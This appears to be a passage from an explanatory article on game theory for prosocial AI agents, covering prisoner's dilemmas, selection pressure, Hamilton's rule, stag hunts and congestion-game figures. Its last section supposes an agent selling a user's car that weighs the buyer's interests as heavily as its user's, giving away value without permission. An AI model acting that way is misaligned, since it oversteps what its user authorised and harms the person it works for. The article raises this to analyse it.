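Choosing whether to build a prosocial agent can therefore also be a prisoner's dilemma. If both farmers use prosocial agents, each gets 2, but either could get 3 by switching to a selfish one. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and cooperate only with those they can verify are prosocial. This would remove the temptation, because a farmer who switched would get 1 instead of 3. But a prosocial instruction in an agent's prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Reward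 transfers avoid this problem if they bind both sides, since neither has to know what the other wants.

Selection could also remove prosocial agents. If partners meet at random in the farmers' dilemma, selfish agents earn 1 more on average than prosocial ones, whatever the proportion of each. Users who choose the highest earners will therefore gradually abandon the prosocial agents, just as GPT-4o died out in the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues.

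Prosocial agents can survive if they meet each other often enough. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a random partner otherwise. Prosocial agents then earn 2*r* − 1 more than selfish ones, so they spread if *r* is above 1/2. This is a case of Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that an animal will help another if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014, *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*). AI agents that deal mostly with copies of themselves could meet this condition without family ties.

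### When concern makes things worse

Agents can also be too considerate. Suppose two firms use the same old software and earn 3 each. If one upgrades alone, it earns 4, but the other can no longer read its files and earns 0. If both upgrade, each earns 5. Selfish firms both upgrade, because upgrading earns each more whatever the other does. But if each firm has a prosocial weight above 1/3, neither will upgrade alone, because the other's loss of 3 outweighs its own gain of 1. The game is then a stag hunt, and the firms can get stuck with the old software.

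Something similar happens in congestion games, where drivers choose routes and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. The table covers roads whose delay rises in proportion to traffic or by a fixed amount per driver. It shows Chen and colleagues' figures for the highest possible total delay, as a multiple of the lowest possible.

| Prosocial weight | Worst equilibrium, each driver affects traffic | Best equilibrium, each driver affects traffic | Worst equilibrium, each driver is negligible |
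|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| **1/2** | 2.80 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| **1** | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If each driver noticeably affects traffic, concern for others can make the worst equilibrium worse. A considerate driver may stay on a slow road to avoid delaying others, even when everyone could travel faster if several drivers moved together. But concern also improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium, and it improves the guarantee for the worst one too if each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. These results are limits over all possible road networks, so they don't show what usually happens. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that games with altruistic drivers often have no equilibrium in which everyone sticks to one route.

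Huang and colleagues point out that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because no route is always the cooperative choice. They also prove that an equilibrium with the highest total remains an equilibrium when all agents care equally about the total. But caring about the total can also create worse equilibria, as in the software example.

### Whose interests can an agent weigh?

An agent that works for a user may not be free to help others at the user's expense. If it is selling the user's car and values the buyer's money as much as the user's, it has no reason to ask for a higher price. The user would do better with a tougher negotiator, even if the user and the buyer would both prefer their agents to cooperate in a social dilemma.

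In the farmers' dilemma, both users gain if both agents are prosocial, so the users could agree in advance to use prosocial agents. They could also sign a reward-transfer contract and leave each agent to maximise its own user's income. Each agent would then cooperate because doing so serves its user. But neither solution covers cases in which the highest total requires one user to lose. Huang and colleagues note that maximising the total can be unfair, and they chose experiments in which the highest total was also the fair outcome. In other cases, an agent that weighs other people's interests needs its user's permission or a rule limiting how much it can give away.
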